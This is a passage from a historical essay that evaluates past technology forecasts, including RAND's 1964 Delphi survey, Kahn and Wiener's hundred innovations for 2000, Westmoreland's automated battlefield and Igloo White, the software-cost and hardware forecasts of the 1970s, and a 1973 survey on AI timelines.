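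The weapons panel also gave separate dates for two conditions, a continuation of current policy and a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, it thought a crash programme would cut the waiting time by at least half. Asking for both dates was sensible because it separated the experts' views of the engineering from their guesses about budgets. When the organisers then asked for a single date that took the chance of a crash programme into account, the answers spread out again, and the precision of the forecasts, which Gordon and Helmer measured as the inverse of the quartile range, fell by about 30 per cent. Much of the uncertainty about weapons was uncertainty about what the government would fund. The automation panel faced the same uncertainty about funding but was not asked for separate dates.

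Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' forecasts into descriptions of the world in 1984 and in 2000. In 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. Sophisticated teaching machines would be in general use, automated libraries would find and reproduce research material, and translating machines would help people communicate across the world. Automation would range from many services to some management decisions. By 2000 it would range from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and a universal language would have evolved through automated communication.

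Most of the computing in the description of 1984 did not exist by that year, and neither did the Moon base or the planetary flights. A worldwide satellite relay did. The population panel, unlike the automation panel, had expected too little change. It forecast a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion.

These descriptions would probably have failed even if every expert had judged well. If ten independent events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening by 1984, the chance that all ten will have happened is less than 3 per cent (0.7 to the tenth power). The description of 1984 lists more than ten developments and presents them as the state of the world. Readers who saw the description without the charts would not have known that the panel's own answers made it very unlikely.

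### The fear of unemployment

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought machines would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought countermeasures, taken in advance or once the trouble had started, would prevent the worst of it. The panel proposed ten countermeasures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. It thought most highly of creating new types of employment, followed by retraining. Other proposals included a 20 per cent shorter working week, retirement five years earlier and two years of compulsory education after high school. The panel gave its lowest ratings to laws protecting household and service jobs from automation, which it considered undesirable and almost useless.

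Gordon and Helmer were gloomier than the majority. They wrote that only the most able people might be needed to run the new economy, and that earning a livelihood might become "no longer a necessity but a privilege". They thought leisure activities might have to be invented to give meaning to the lives of people who had become economically useless. The panel's longest-range remedy was an international agreement guaranteeing everyone in the world a minimum income from the output of automated industry. The median forecast for this agreement was 2024, and no such agreement exists.

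American employment has more than doubled since 1964. The highest monthly unemployment rate since then, just under 15 per cent in April 2020, was caused by a pandemic. The panel was wrong about jobs partly because most of the machines it expected to put people out of work by the late 1970s did not exist by then. But its forecast that automation would displace a quarter of the workforce also rested on the assumption that displaced workers would not find other work, and for sixty years most of them did. One respondent insisted in a note to the organisers that there was no relation between the level of technology and the level of employment. The note appears in an appendix of quotations and seems to have had no effect on the forecast.

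### Objections to the method

Gordon and Helmer listed most of their survey's weaknesses themselves. Too many people dropped out, the rounds took too long, and perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous. They regretted asking for exact dates for things that happen gradually. Experts had answered questions outside their own fields, and Gordon and Helmer thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

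The organisers also answered a more philosophical objection from one of their panellists, that publishing a forecast may alter the event it predicts. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that an event will happen if the organisers announce a probability of *x*. If people ignore the announcement, *f* is the same for every *x*. If it encourages them to bring the event about, *f* rises as *x* rises, and if it provokes them into preventing the event, *f* falls. In each case, if the graph of *f* has no jumps, it must meet the line on which *f*(*x*) = *x*. If the organisers announce the value of *x* at that point, the event will have exactly the probability they announced, so an honest and consistent forecast is always possible.

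The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a panel would find the right value. When *f* rises, there may also be several such points, and a forecaster could then choose among forecasts that would each prove consistent. A funding body that reads an optimistic forecast and one that reads a pessimistic forecast may both see their expectations confirmed.

The most thorough attack on the Delphi method came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the Air Force, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with American psychologists' standards for tests and questionnaires. He found that it met almost none of them. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen their experts, rarely reported statistical error, and didn't repeat a survey later with a fresh panel. He recommended that companies and governments stop using the method until experiments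 had validated it.

Sackman's complaint about vague questions has held up best. He imagined a survey that asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. An expert thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, while others could give dates for the telephone, radio or television, or some date after 2000. He compared such questions to inkblots, in which people see whatever is already on their minds. He also thought respondents gave them very little time. When he took part in a Delphi survey of 207 questions for Bell Canada, he finished in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds each, and told the director he had no confidence in his answers.

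Sackman also doubted that experts forecast better than other people. Over several years he had asked graduate students in his course on computers and society to put the 1964 automation items in their expected order. The typical student's order had a correlation of about 0.70 with the panel's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. In the Bell Canada research, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave much the same forecasts about communications in the home. Sackman admitted that his classroom exercise was informal, and his students had the advantage of answering about six years after the panel.

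Students could also agree with the panel and still be wrong. For the eleven items in the table that have arrived, the correlation between the panel's order and the actual order is about 0.55. Eleven items are too few to prove much, but the figure suggests that the experts had some idea of the order of arrival, even though their dates were poor. Students who largely shared their order probably did too. Judging which tasks are easier for a computer may require only a reasonable acquaintance with the field, but nobody in 1964 knew enough to say how long the hard ones would take.

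Sackman's other main criticism was that the method itself produces agreement. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light that seemed to move. Each person alone reported a different amount of movement, but their estimates soon converged when they heard one another's. Sackman argued that telling experts the median has the same effect, and that they take it for the correct answer. The IQ item fits his description well, since its range narrowed round after round and ended up excluding the true date. It is not clear evidence, however, because the organisers were changing the question at the same time.

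Some supporters of Delphi said that the standards didn't apply because a Delphi survey isn't a psychological test. Sackman replied that sampling and reliability matter in any research on people. Other supporters pointed to experiments at RAND. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy improved from one round to the next on questions whose answers researchers could check. Sackman objected that these experiments revealed little about the distant future because many of them used almanac questions, such as the population of a city.

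Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had already tried to close part of that gap. They put 40 questions about the near future to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and later established the answers to 32. The method worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions, and the spread of a group's answers was a better guide to its accuracy. This supports the method, but only for short-range forecasts. Students predicting next year's events know the current state of affairs, and most things change little in a year, whereas the automation panel was typically looking twenty years ahead.

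Sackman discussed a test in which two groups of experts separately dated the same 55 events. For events they expected before 1990, the standard deviation of the differences between the groups' medians was 3.5 years, which Sackman thought was too much for forecasts less than twenty years ahead. But it looks small compared with the errors in the 1964 forecasts. Two panels could evidently agree to within a few years while both were wrong by decades, because they had read the same journals and held the same assumptions.

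Gordon and Helmer defended their panel by arguing that the objections to it also apply to unsystematic private intuition, usually with more force. Sackman preferred the kind of engineering study that NASA and the Air Force had made of communication satellites and long-endurance aircraft. Such a study sets out the present state of the technology and its assumptions, and projects specific measurements forward. That works well for an aircraft's range, but it would have been much harder for translation or diagnosis, because in 1964 nobody knew what to measure.

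Few Delphi organisers went back to their experts to check how accurate the forecasts had been. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes an exception, in which researchers asked the contributors to a different Delphi forecast, made in 1969, to review their predictions. After eight years the forecasts had already proved too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

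## 1967: "The Year 2000" and its computing forecasts

Three years after RAND's survey, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of one hundred technical innovations they expected by the year 2000. About a fifth of the items concern computers, communications or automation. Kahn and Wiener drew up the list themselves, with suggestions from four other people, rather than polling a panel.

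Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who had spent about a dozen years at RAND and made his name with studies of nuclear war. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, he began to turn from military strategy to the long-range future in the mid-1960s. In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000. Its thirty members, who included Kahn, asked him for a list of likely and possible developments to use as a starting point. In *Herman Kahn*, a recorded lecture at Tufts University, he said that his Hudson Institute did this work on grants, not contracts, and did not yet do such studies well enough to trust their guidance. The list is a borderline military forecast. It came from a military strategist's institute and includes missile and space defences, but the armed services did not commission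 it and most of it concerns civilian life.

### A hundred near-certainties

The list appeared in the journal *Daedalus* in the summer of 1967 and in the book *The Year 2000* that autumn. *Toward the Year 2000* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967), the journal version, said that innovation in all hundred areas "will almost certainly occur". Kahn and Wiener thought most readers would regard the first 25 as progress. The next 25 were controversial, for example because they threatened privacy or might spread nuclear weapons. They included the last 50 partly to show that anyone could produce such a list "fairly easily". All the items share the same deadline of 2000.

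The New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, an August 1967 newspaper report, highlighted forecasts of a pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Pocket telephones and computers were in tens of millions of homes by 2000, but nobody has produced programmed dreams or artificial moons.

The pocket telephone is a notable success because RAND's automation panel had considered a pocket computer and a personal telephone number but left both out of its final chart. Kahn and Wiener kept both ideas in one item, which covers personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", and other personal equipment for communication and computing. They did not need anyone else's agreement, so they could keep an idea that a panel might have dropped.

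### Eight judges and a five-point scale

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list soon after its deadline. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast, giving 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 to a good one that had come true, 3 to an event that had not happened but still might, 4 to a forecast that was wrong, and 5 to one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

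Under this rule, an item can fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had happened. If those seven give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 17/8, or 2.125, which is too high to pass. Each 3 has to be offset by a 1 from another judge. The scale also combines whether the event happened with how impressive the prediction was, so a judge who found a correct forecast unremarkable could not offset a sceptical colleague's 3. Muehlhauser adds that averaging these ratings is technically improper, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, though he doubts that this changed the overall result much.

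The four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and similar work, and cheap ballistic missile defence. Albright also sorted the items into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent right, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Kott and Perconti later found a similar gap between information technologies and physical ones in forecasts from the 1990s.

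Muehlhauser decided that scoring the list again would add little, because Albright's method was reasonable. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, did score it again. He had been surprised that Albright's figure was so far below the roughly 67 per cent that he and his colleagues had found for their own forecasts. Grading more harshly than usual, he judged that 49 of the hundred had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 had come close. His result suggests that the panel was not unusually severe, though the check was not blind, since Hines knew Albright's result and had worked with him.

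Both scores are far below what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote in the book that for each item a responsible person could argue that success before 2000 was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser thought this could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or that they gave 90 to 95 of the items a good chance each, perhaps 65 to 90 per cent. Even on the second reading, they should have expected at least nearly 60 successes.

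The first reading is probably right. The book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent, so each item on the main list should have had a probability above 83 per cent. The journal's phrase "almost certainly" also supports this reading. Muehlhauser compares the forecasts' accuracy with a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse over the whole list, but about as well as those people on computers and communication.

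### What the 80 per cent covers

Twenty-one items are about computers, electronic communication or recording, automation or robots. Which items belong in this group is a matter of judgement, and Albright's field may not match it exactly. Fourteen of the twenty-one need only equipment that stores, copies or sends information faster, more cheaply or in more places. The table gives their scores as of the end of 2000.

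| Item | Position at the end of 2000 | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasive business use of computers for information | Nearly every large firm in rich countries | Yes |
| Cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication | Internet, optical fibre and mobile networks | Yes |
| Pagers, perhaps pocket phones | Over 100 million American mobile subscriptions | Yes |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Common in Europe, Japan and the United States | Yes |
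| Simple, cheap video recording | Video recorders in most American homes | Yes |
| Central or linked records on people and firms | Credit bureaus and government databases | Yes |
| Home education by video and computer | Courses on tape, on disc and online | Yes |
| Conference television | Video meeting rooms in large firms | Yes |
| Copies at under a cent a page, then in colour | About 5 cents in 2000 prices, which copiers met | Yes |
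| Small battery television for under $20 | About $100 in 2000 prices, which pocket sets met | Yes |
| Wired video for telephone and television, and fast facsimile | Cable television and fax, but few video telephones | Partly |
| Universal real-time credit, audit and banking | Instant card checks, but many payments took days | Partly |
| Time on shared computers, sold by the meter | Hourly online services, but most users had their own machines | Partly |
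| Widespread use of fluid amplifiers | Rare | No |

Fluid amplifiers are control devices that use jets of gas or liquid instead of electric currents. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to build computers from them. The item on fluid amplifiers is the only one in the table that names a particular component, and the only complete failure. The other thirteen describe what people would be able to do and don't specify the hardware.

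The remaining seven items need a machine to take over some of the judgement or physical work that people do.

| Item | Position at the end of 2000 | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated or more mechanised housekeeping | More appliances, but no household robots in wide use | Yes, as worded |
| General automation of management and production | Common in factories, but managers still made the decisions | Partly |
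| Cheap one-off goods through computer design and automated production | Computers designed and cut parts, but one-offs stayed expensive | Partly |
| Extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans | Roughly 750,000 industrial robots, nearly all in factories | Partly |
| Home computers to run the household and communicate | In half of American homes, used for communication | Partly |
| Computers as intellectual and professional assistants | Good at calculation and design, poor at conversation | Partly |
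| Automated grocery and department stores | Barcode scanners, with staff at the tills | No |

If only full successes count, the first group scores 10 out of 14 (71 per cent) and the second 1 out of 7 (14 per cent). The one success in the second group depends on the words "or more mechanised", which a better dishwasher satisfies. With half marks for partial successes, the groups score 82 and 50 per cent. If partial successes count in full, they score 93 and 86 per cent, and the difference almost disappears. All 21 items together score 52, 71 or 90 per cent, depending on the rule. Albright's 80 per cent is well within that range, so it doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener foresaw what machines would be able to do by themselves.

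The item on intellectual assistance shows how a broad forecast can look more successful than it was. Its examples include translation, teaching, literary research, medical diagnosis, traffic control, crime detection, calculation and design. By 2000 computers were helping with most of these, though few doctors used one to make a diagnosis. A free website translated text using SYSTRAN, which the Air Force had adopted in 1969, but the results were rough. The item ends with the suggestion that a computer might be, "to some degree", a "general intellectual collaborator". No computer in 2000 fitted that description, but a judge could reasonably give the item a 2 based on the rest of it.

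That phrase is the closest the list comes to machine intelligence. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence first among the book's less likely possibilities, so neither Albright's panel nor Hines scored it. RAND's panel, by contrast, had given 1990 as its median date for a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test. Kahn and Wiener's computing record looks much better than the RAND panel's partly because they left the hardest forecast off the list that people later scored.

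### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation is that the technologies behind computers and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could rely on both trends. He thought the two trends sustained each other. Cheaper components make it cheaper to try new ideas, so more people learn the technology and contribute to it, and their work makes the components cheaper still.

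A visible trend was not enough to make a forecast accurate. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years, and Kahn and Wiener listed giant supersonic jets among the new vehicles they expected. But the speed record that a crewed rocket plane set in October 1967 still stands, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the late 1960s. Albright's condition about cost may explain the difference. Each gain in aircraft speed made flying more expensive, while each gain in computer speed made calculation cheaper. But Albright based this explanation on the hundred forecasts, so they cannot also be used to test it.

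Another reason for the high score is that many of the computing items already existed in some form. By the end of 1965, companies were selling pagers, office copiers, a home video recorder and time on shared computers, AT&T had opened public video telephone booths in three cities, and a commercial satellite was relaying television across the Atlantic. For these items, Kahn and Wiener only had to forecast that an expensive product would become cheap and common. Human hibernation, one of the worst failures, had no early version, and nobody knew whether it was possible.

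Falling costs are also a poor guide to which tasks a faster machine will be able to do. The fastest computers of 2000 were roughly a million times as fast as those of 1967, but they could not act as a general collaborator or run a shop without staff.

### A deadline without dates

Kahn and Wiener gave every item on their list the same deadline, 2000, so a forecaster who expected home video recorders in 1970 and one who expected them in 1999 would both have been right. The list therefore can't show how well they judged timing, and it gives no delay ratios for the successes. For late arrivals, it gives only a lower bound on the ratio. Chatbots that could serve as general collaborators reached the public at the end of 2022, 55 years after the list. The forecast allowed at most 33 years, so the delay ratio is at least 55/33, or about 1.7. It would be higher if they had expected such chatbots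 well before 2000, as they did most items.

Muehlhauser also points out that there is no baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each of the hundred innovations was, so it is impossible to say how much of the 45 per cent, or the 80, an ordinary engineer would have got right. Vague wording adds more uncertainty, since Albright's judges agreed most about concrete items such as satellite broadcasts to homes and least about vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit. Comparing fields is more reliable than relying on any single percentage, because the same judges applied the same scale to all of them, but the comparison still favours fields whose items were easier to satisfy.

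Fred Iklé, another member of the commission, raised a different objection in the essay printed directly after the list. He argued that checking whether predictions come true cannot separate good ones from bad, because trivial and useless predictions also come true. He thought a prediction meant to guide action should describe the consequences of the choices open to people, and he complained that much current writing about the future consisted of "random predictions" that made no difference to what anyone would do. The complaint applies to Kahn and Wiener's hundred items. The list gave shared computers and fluid amplifiers the same deadline and the same near-certainty, so it would not have helped someone in 1967 decide which research to fund.

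## 1969 to 1976: the automated battlefield and the future cost of computers

Two years after Kahn and Wiener published their list, General William Westmoreland, the head of the US Army, predicted that within ten years sensors and computers would find the enemy and direct fire at him. Westmoreland had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968. His forecast had a shorter deadline than Kahn and Wiener's and a research budget behind it. Over the next few years the Air Force and RAND made narrower forecasts about the speed and cost of computers.

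### Westmoreland's ten years

In October 1969 Westmoreland told the Association of the United States Army, which has many members from the defence industry, that data links, computers and automated fire control would let an army locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. In the text printed in the Congressional Record, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he also predicted round-the-clock surveillance of combat areas and first shots that almost always killed. He expected an army that always knew where the enemy was to have less need for large forces to pin him down. With cooperation from industry, he said, "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield".

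He argued from history, noting that armies had taken hundreds of years to achieve the mobility of the armoured division, but only a little over two decades more to create a division that moved by helicopter. A few far-sighted officers had seen what was coming in the clumsy tanks of the First World War and the helicopters of the 1950s, and he thought the sensors used in Vietnam were a similar early sign. His past examples were all early machines that later succeeded. The atomic aircraft engine, which von Karman had thought promising in 1945, would have been a counterexample.

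Westmoreland's statement was partly a goal. He had just appointed a general to coordinate the work, was setting up a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas, and was asking an audience of suppliers for help. He was also more optimistic than RAND's 1964 panel, which had expected an "automated tactical capability" by 1984 at the latest.

### What the sensors in Laos had shown

His best evidence was a secret programme called Igloo White, which the Air Force was using against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. A Harvard law professor proposed a barrier across the trail in January 1966. Defence secretary Robert McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study the idea.

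According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Jasons thought that the Air Force could perhaps install the system within "a year or so from go-ahead", mostly with parts that already existed or nearly did. McNamara appointed a general to build it in September 1966, and the first relay aircraft flew an operational mission 14 months later, in November 1967. The delay ratio is about 1.2 if "a year or so" means 12 months. The cost forecast was worse. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that the scientists expected to spend perhaps $800 million, not counting aircraft. The surveillance equipment alone cost $1.68 billion, and running it cost about another $200 million a year.

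Aircraft dropped sensors in strings of five or six along known roads, so that at least three in each string would survive. Some hung in trees and listened, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibration. Their signals were weak, so an aircraft circling overhead relayed them to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its speed and direction and tell a controller where to send bombers. The bombers sometimes arrived within five minutes.

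By October 1969 the evidence looked encouraging. Even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier, agreed that sensors had tracked enemy troops very effectively during the siege of their base at Khe Sanh in early 1968. The Air Force had reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the trail in the 1968–69 dry season, and its claims rose to 10,000 in the next season and about 20,000 in the one after.

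Few officials accepted the largest figure. Senate staff pointed out that it greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would reduce 20,000 trucks to 5,000. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims because they roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. Nalty is less convinced, because most of the Soviet trucks for the 1972 invasion arrived at least six weeks before it began, so North Vietnam probably ordered them for the invasion rather than to replace losses.

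The results were weakest where the system came closest to Westmoreland's forecast. In an operation called Commando Bolt, crews bombed convoys at night using only sensor signals and plotted coordinates. An Air Force general doubted that anyone could prove the operation had destroyed a single truck. The most effective weapon was the AC-130 gunship, a converted transport plane whose crew mostly found targets with their own instruments. Laser-guided bombs rarely missed, but they could be used only after someone had seen the truck.

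The North Vietnamese also learned to deceive the sensors. They drove animals along the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in trees to confuse the devices that detected people by smell. In March 1972 they invaded South Vietnam with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, who analysed the failure for the Air Force, concluded that the sensors had covered only the known roads that vehicles could use. Covering the others would have taken many more sensors and much more reconnaissance, and he thought the expense and loss of life would have been prohibitive. The siege of Khe Sanh had been an easier test because the defenders knew roughly where the enemy had to come from.

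The sensors also could not tell soldiers from civilians. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, quoted a general who told senators in 1970 that he could identify an enemy only if a microphone picked up voices and the conversation revealed who they were. Otherwise a commander had to use his judgement. An investigator at the same hearings asked a major about false alarms, and the major replied that the Army now called them "non-targetable" activations.

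### The forecast in 1980, 1991 and the 2020s

Westmoreland didn't define the automated battlefield, so its parts have to be scored separately.

| Part of the forecast | 1980 | 1991 (Gulf War) | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that work out how to aim artillery | American units begin to receive them | Standard | Standard |
| Surveillance of the whole battlefield, day and night | Partial, from aircraft, radar and ground sensors | Two prototype radar aircraft follow vehicles across open desert | Drones watch most of the front in Ukraine |
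| Fire within minutes of finding a target | Artillery | Artillery, but crews fly most air strikes to a plan made a day or more ahead | Common for artillery and drones |
| First shot almost certain to kill | Some guided weapons, in good conditions | Under a tenth of bombs are guided | Guided weapons are common, but jamming and defences stop many |
| Less need for large forces | No | No: the United States sends over 500,000 troops | Partly: drones thin out the front lines, but both armies remain very large |

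Only the artillery computers arrived roughly on time. If the fighting in Ukraine from 2022 counts as the arrival of continuous surveillance, it took 53 years instead of ten, a delay ratio of 5.3. Counting the radar aircraft of 1991 instead would lower the ratio to 2.2, but they were prototypes, and the desert had none of the cover that had hidden the trucks in Laos. Near-certain success with the first shot has still not been achieved after 57 years.

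It is hard to say how much the Army and the other services spent on this goal. The Emerald complained that the automated battlefield had no line in the budget, no lead contractor and no public timetable, so nobody could accuse it of falling behind schedule. In 1970 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee put the spending so far at $1.685 billion, a critical senator said over $2 billion, and a subcommittee then found that Congress had approved $3.25 billion. Since the programme received billions, a lack of money doesn't easily explain a delay of several decades.

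The Army tried again after 2000 with Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles, robots and sensors linked by a network, but cancelled the programme in 2009. In January 2018 another chief of staff, General Mark Milley, spoke to the same association as Westmoreland. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that he wanted weapons ten times better than current ones and expected listeners to bring up Future Combat Systems. The army he described would depend on robotics, artificial intelligence and other technologies that, according to *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018), did not yet exist.

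### Software at 90 per cent of the cost

The U.S. Air Force's *Information Processing/Data Automation Implications of Air Force Command and Control Requirements* (1972), usually shortened to CCIP-85, examined the computers the service would need in the 1980s for command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and issue orders. It contained a graph that became one of the best-known forecasts in computing. Software accounted for less than a fifth of the cost of computing in 1955, and the graph showed it rising to 90 per cent by 1985, with hardware making up the rest. Barry Boehm, a RAND computer scientist who had worked on the study, republished the graph in his May 1973 article *Software and Its Impact*.

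The Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023), a blog post on the history of the graph, found no list of projects behind it. A RAND report that Boehm wrote in December 1972 does give three examples:

- The Air Force estimated that it would spend three times as much on software as on hardware, which makes software 75 per cent of the total.
- One military command system needed $722 million of software and between $50 million and $100 million of hardware, so software took 88 to 94 per cent.
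- NASA had recently spent $200 million on software and $100 million on hardware, or 67 per cent on software.

All three were large government customers buying software that nobody had written before. The 1955 figure may come from a 1968 article by Werner Frank, who had made a similar forecast.

The blog's author also found an equation that fits the curve almost perfectly. For a year *y*, the software share in per cent is

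6.2 + 85.3 / (1 + e^((1965 − *y*)/4.8)).

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. It gives 16 per cent for 1955, 49 per cent for 1965, 78 per cent for 1973 and 90 per cent for 1985. Real budgets would be scattered around the curve, so such a close fit suggests that someone drew it through a few estimates, including one for the end point.

In 1982 Harvey Cragon argued that the forecast was failing. He cited several large groups of computer users whose split between hardware and software costs was about the same as Boehm's figures for the early 1970s, so software's share had not risen in a decade. He thought that Boehm's data described projects in which a customer pays once to develop a new system. Suppose a program costs $9 million to write and runs on machines that cost $1 million each. Software is 90 per cent of the total cost with one installation,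 47 per cent with ten, and 8 per cent with a hundred.

Boehm replied to Cragon, corrected some misreadings and said that they agreed on the main points. Their claims do seem compatible. Software probably did take most of the cost of one-off command systems, the subject of CCIP-85, but the forecast was wrong about computing in general, which is how most people repeated it. Frank went further in 1983, calling the forecast "Myth No. 1" and accepting part of the blame himself. He reproduced fifteen graphs from articles that had presented the prediction as a measured fact.

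Forecasters had few measurements to check their predictions against. Basili and Zelkowitz (1979), in *Measuring Software Development Characteristics in the Local Environment*, put American software spending at $10 billion in 1973 and probably $15–25 billion by the time they wrote. They warned that these were only estimates because the industry collected little data about itself. When 1985 drew near and software's share of computing costs had not reached 90 per cent, forecasters moved the date. The trend in figures from a 1984 report implied that software would take 84 per cent of the Defense Department's computing budget by 1990, but it is unclear whether it did.

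The forecast also assumed that cheaper hardware would mean less spending on hardware. If a customer in 1973 spent $25 on hardware for every $75 on software, and hardware then became ten times cheaper, the same hardware would cost $2.50 and software would be 97 per cent of the total. Cragon's figures suggest that customers bought far more computing instead. *Computer Software* (Armerding, 1968), another RAND paper, had argued that better performance at a lower cost per answer more than made up for the expense of software. Both forecasts could be right, since computing can become cheaper overall while software takes a larger share of the cost.

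### Turn's forecast of hardware

Rein Turn, also at RAND, forecast the hardware. His main report for the Air Force was the 229-page *Air Force command and control information processing in the 1980s* (1972). Turn (1974), in *Computers in the 1980s*, gave a shorter forecast for 1975 to 1990. He first projected the speed, power use, size and cost of circuits, then worked out how fast machines of several designs built from those circuits would run. Turn (1975), in *Computer Systems Technology Forecast*, forecast at least a tenfold improvement in processor and memory performance for the 1980s, with similar gains in size, weight, reliability and cost.

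The table compares products from about the time of that forecast with products on sale in 1985.

| Measure | Mid-1970s | 1985 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits on a memory chip | 4,096 | 262,144 | 64 times |
| Clock speed of a Motorola microprocessor | 1 MHz | 16 MHz | 16 times |
| Peak speed of a Cray supercomputer, in calculations per second | 160 million (1976) | 1.9 billion | 12 times |

By the end of 1985 the larger memory chip cost no more than the smaller one had ten years earlier, so the price per bit had fallen at least 64-fold. Turn's forecast of at least a tenfold improvement was right on every measure, though it set no upper limit and so was easier to meet. Tenfold was close for supercomputers and far too low for memory.

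Such forecasts are easier to compare as annual rates. If something improves by a factor *R* over *n* years, the annual factor is *R* to the power 1/*n*. A tenfold improvement in ten years is an annual factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26, which is 26 per cent a year. The 64-fold gain in memory is 52 per cent a year. Doubling the annual rate produced more than six times as much improvement after a decade.

A forecaster in 1975 could have come closer by extending the trend in memory chips. The standard chip held 1,024 bits in 1970 and 4,096 in 1974, so capacity had doubled every two years. Eleven more years at that rate gives 4,096 × 2^5.5, or about 185,000 bits in 1985. A forecaster who thought this fourfold increase had taken three years would have got 4,096 × 4^(11/3), or about 660,000 bits. The actual figure, 262,144, lies between the two. When growth is exponential, a large error in the level at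 a given date can correspond to a small error in timing. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3.6, but the slower trend reaches 262,144 bits in 1986 and the faster one in 1983.

This is reassuring only if the trend continues. Forecasters could also be too bold about hardware. An earlier RAND paper forecast that computers would become 200 times faster and 500 times cheaper by 1975. Over ten years, that would require speed to rise by 70 per cent a year and cost to fall by 46 per cent a year. Another decade at the same rate would have made computers 40,000 times faster than at the start.

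Turn also saw that the military would not automatically share in these gains. Competition in the commercial market was driving the improvement in chips, and the market for rugged, extremely reliable versions for aircraft and weapons was much smaller. Comparing his forecast with commercial products therefore overstates how advanced the Air Force's equipment was in 1985. In 1980 the Defense Department began its own programme to develop fast chips for weapons.

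### What AI researchers expected in 1973

While Turn was extrapolating from measured trends, Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, calls this 1973 survey by far the earliest to ask experts when machines would reach human level. Almost all the respondents expected this to take more than twenty years, and their answers divided roughly between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

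Researchers in 1973 were much more cautious than Simon had been in 1965. Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, and thinks that many experts afterwards learned from the failure of the early forecasts. Researchers in 1973 could also look at actual machines. The Emerald reported that the Pentagon was paying for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that could pick out wooden blocks and knock them over, and for one at MIT that could tell faces apart.

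Respondents who expected human-level machines in about twenty years were wrong, with a delay ratio already above 2.6. Those who chose fifty years pointed to around 2023, soon after general chatbots reached the public. They were nearly right if "human level" meant intellectual work, but if it included manual work, their forecast has still not come true, and neither has Simon's.

Even a nearly correct answer might be partly luck. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, because less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see how to build it and more than fifty seems overconfident. Michie's respondents had no curves like Turn's to extend, because nobody had a measure of progress towards human-level intelligence. Trend methods did better than expert opinion in a later statistical comparison, but computing power was the only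 relevant trend available in 1973. Four decades later, most AI scientists Muehlhauser consulted thought that software, not hardware, would determine when human-level machines arrived.

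## 1983 to 1993: dated goals for military artificial intelligence

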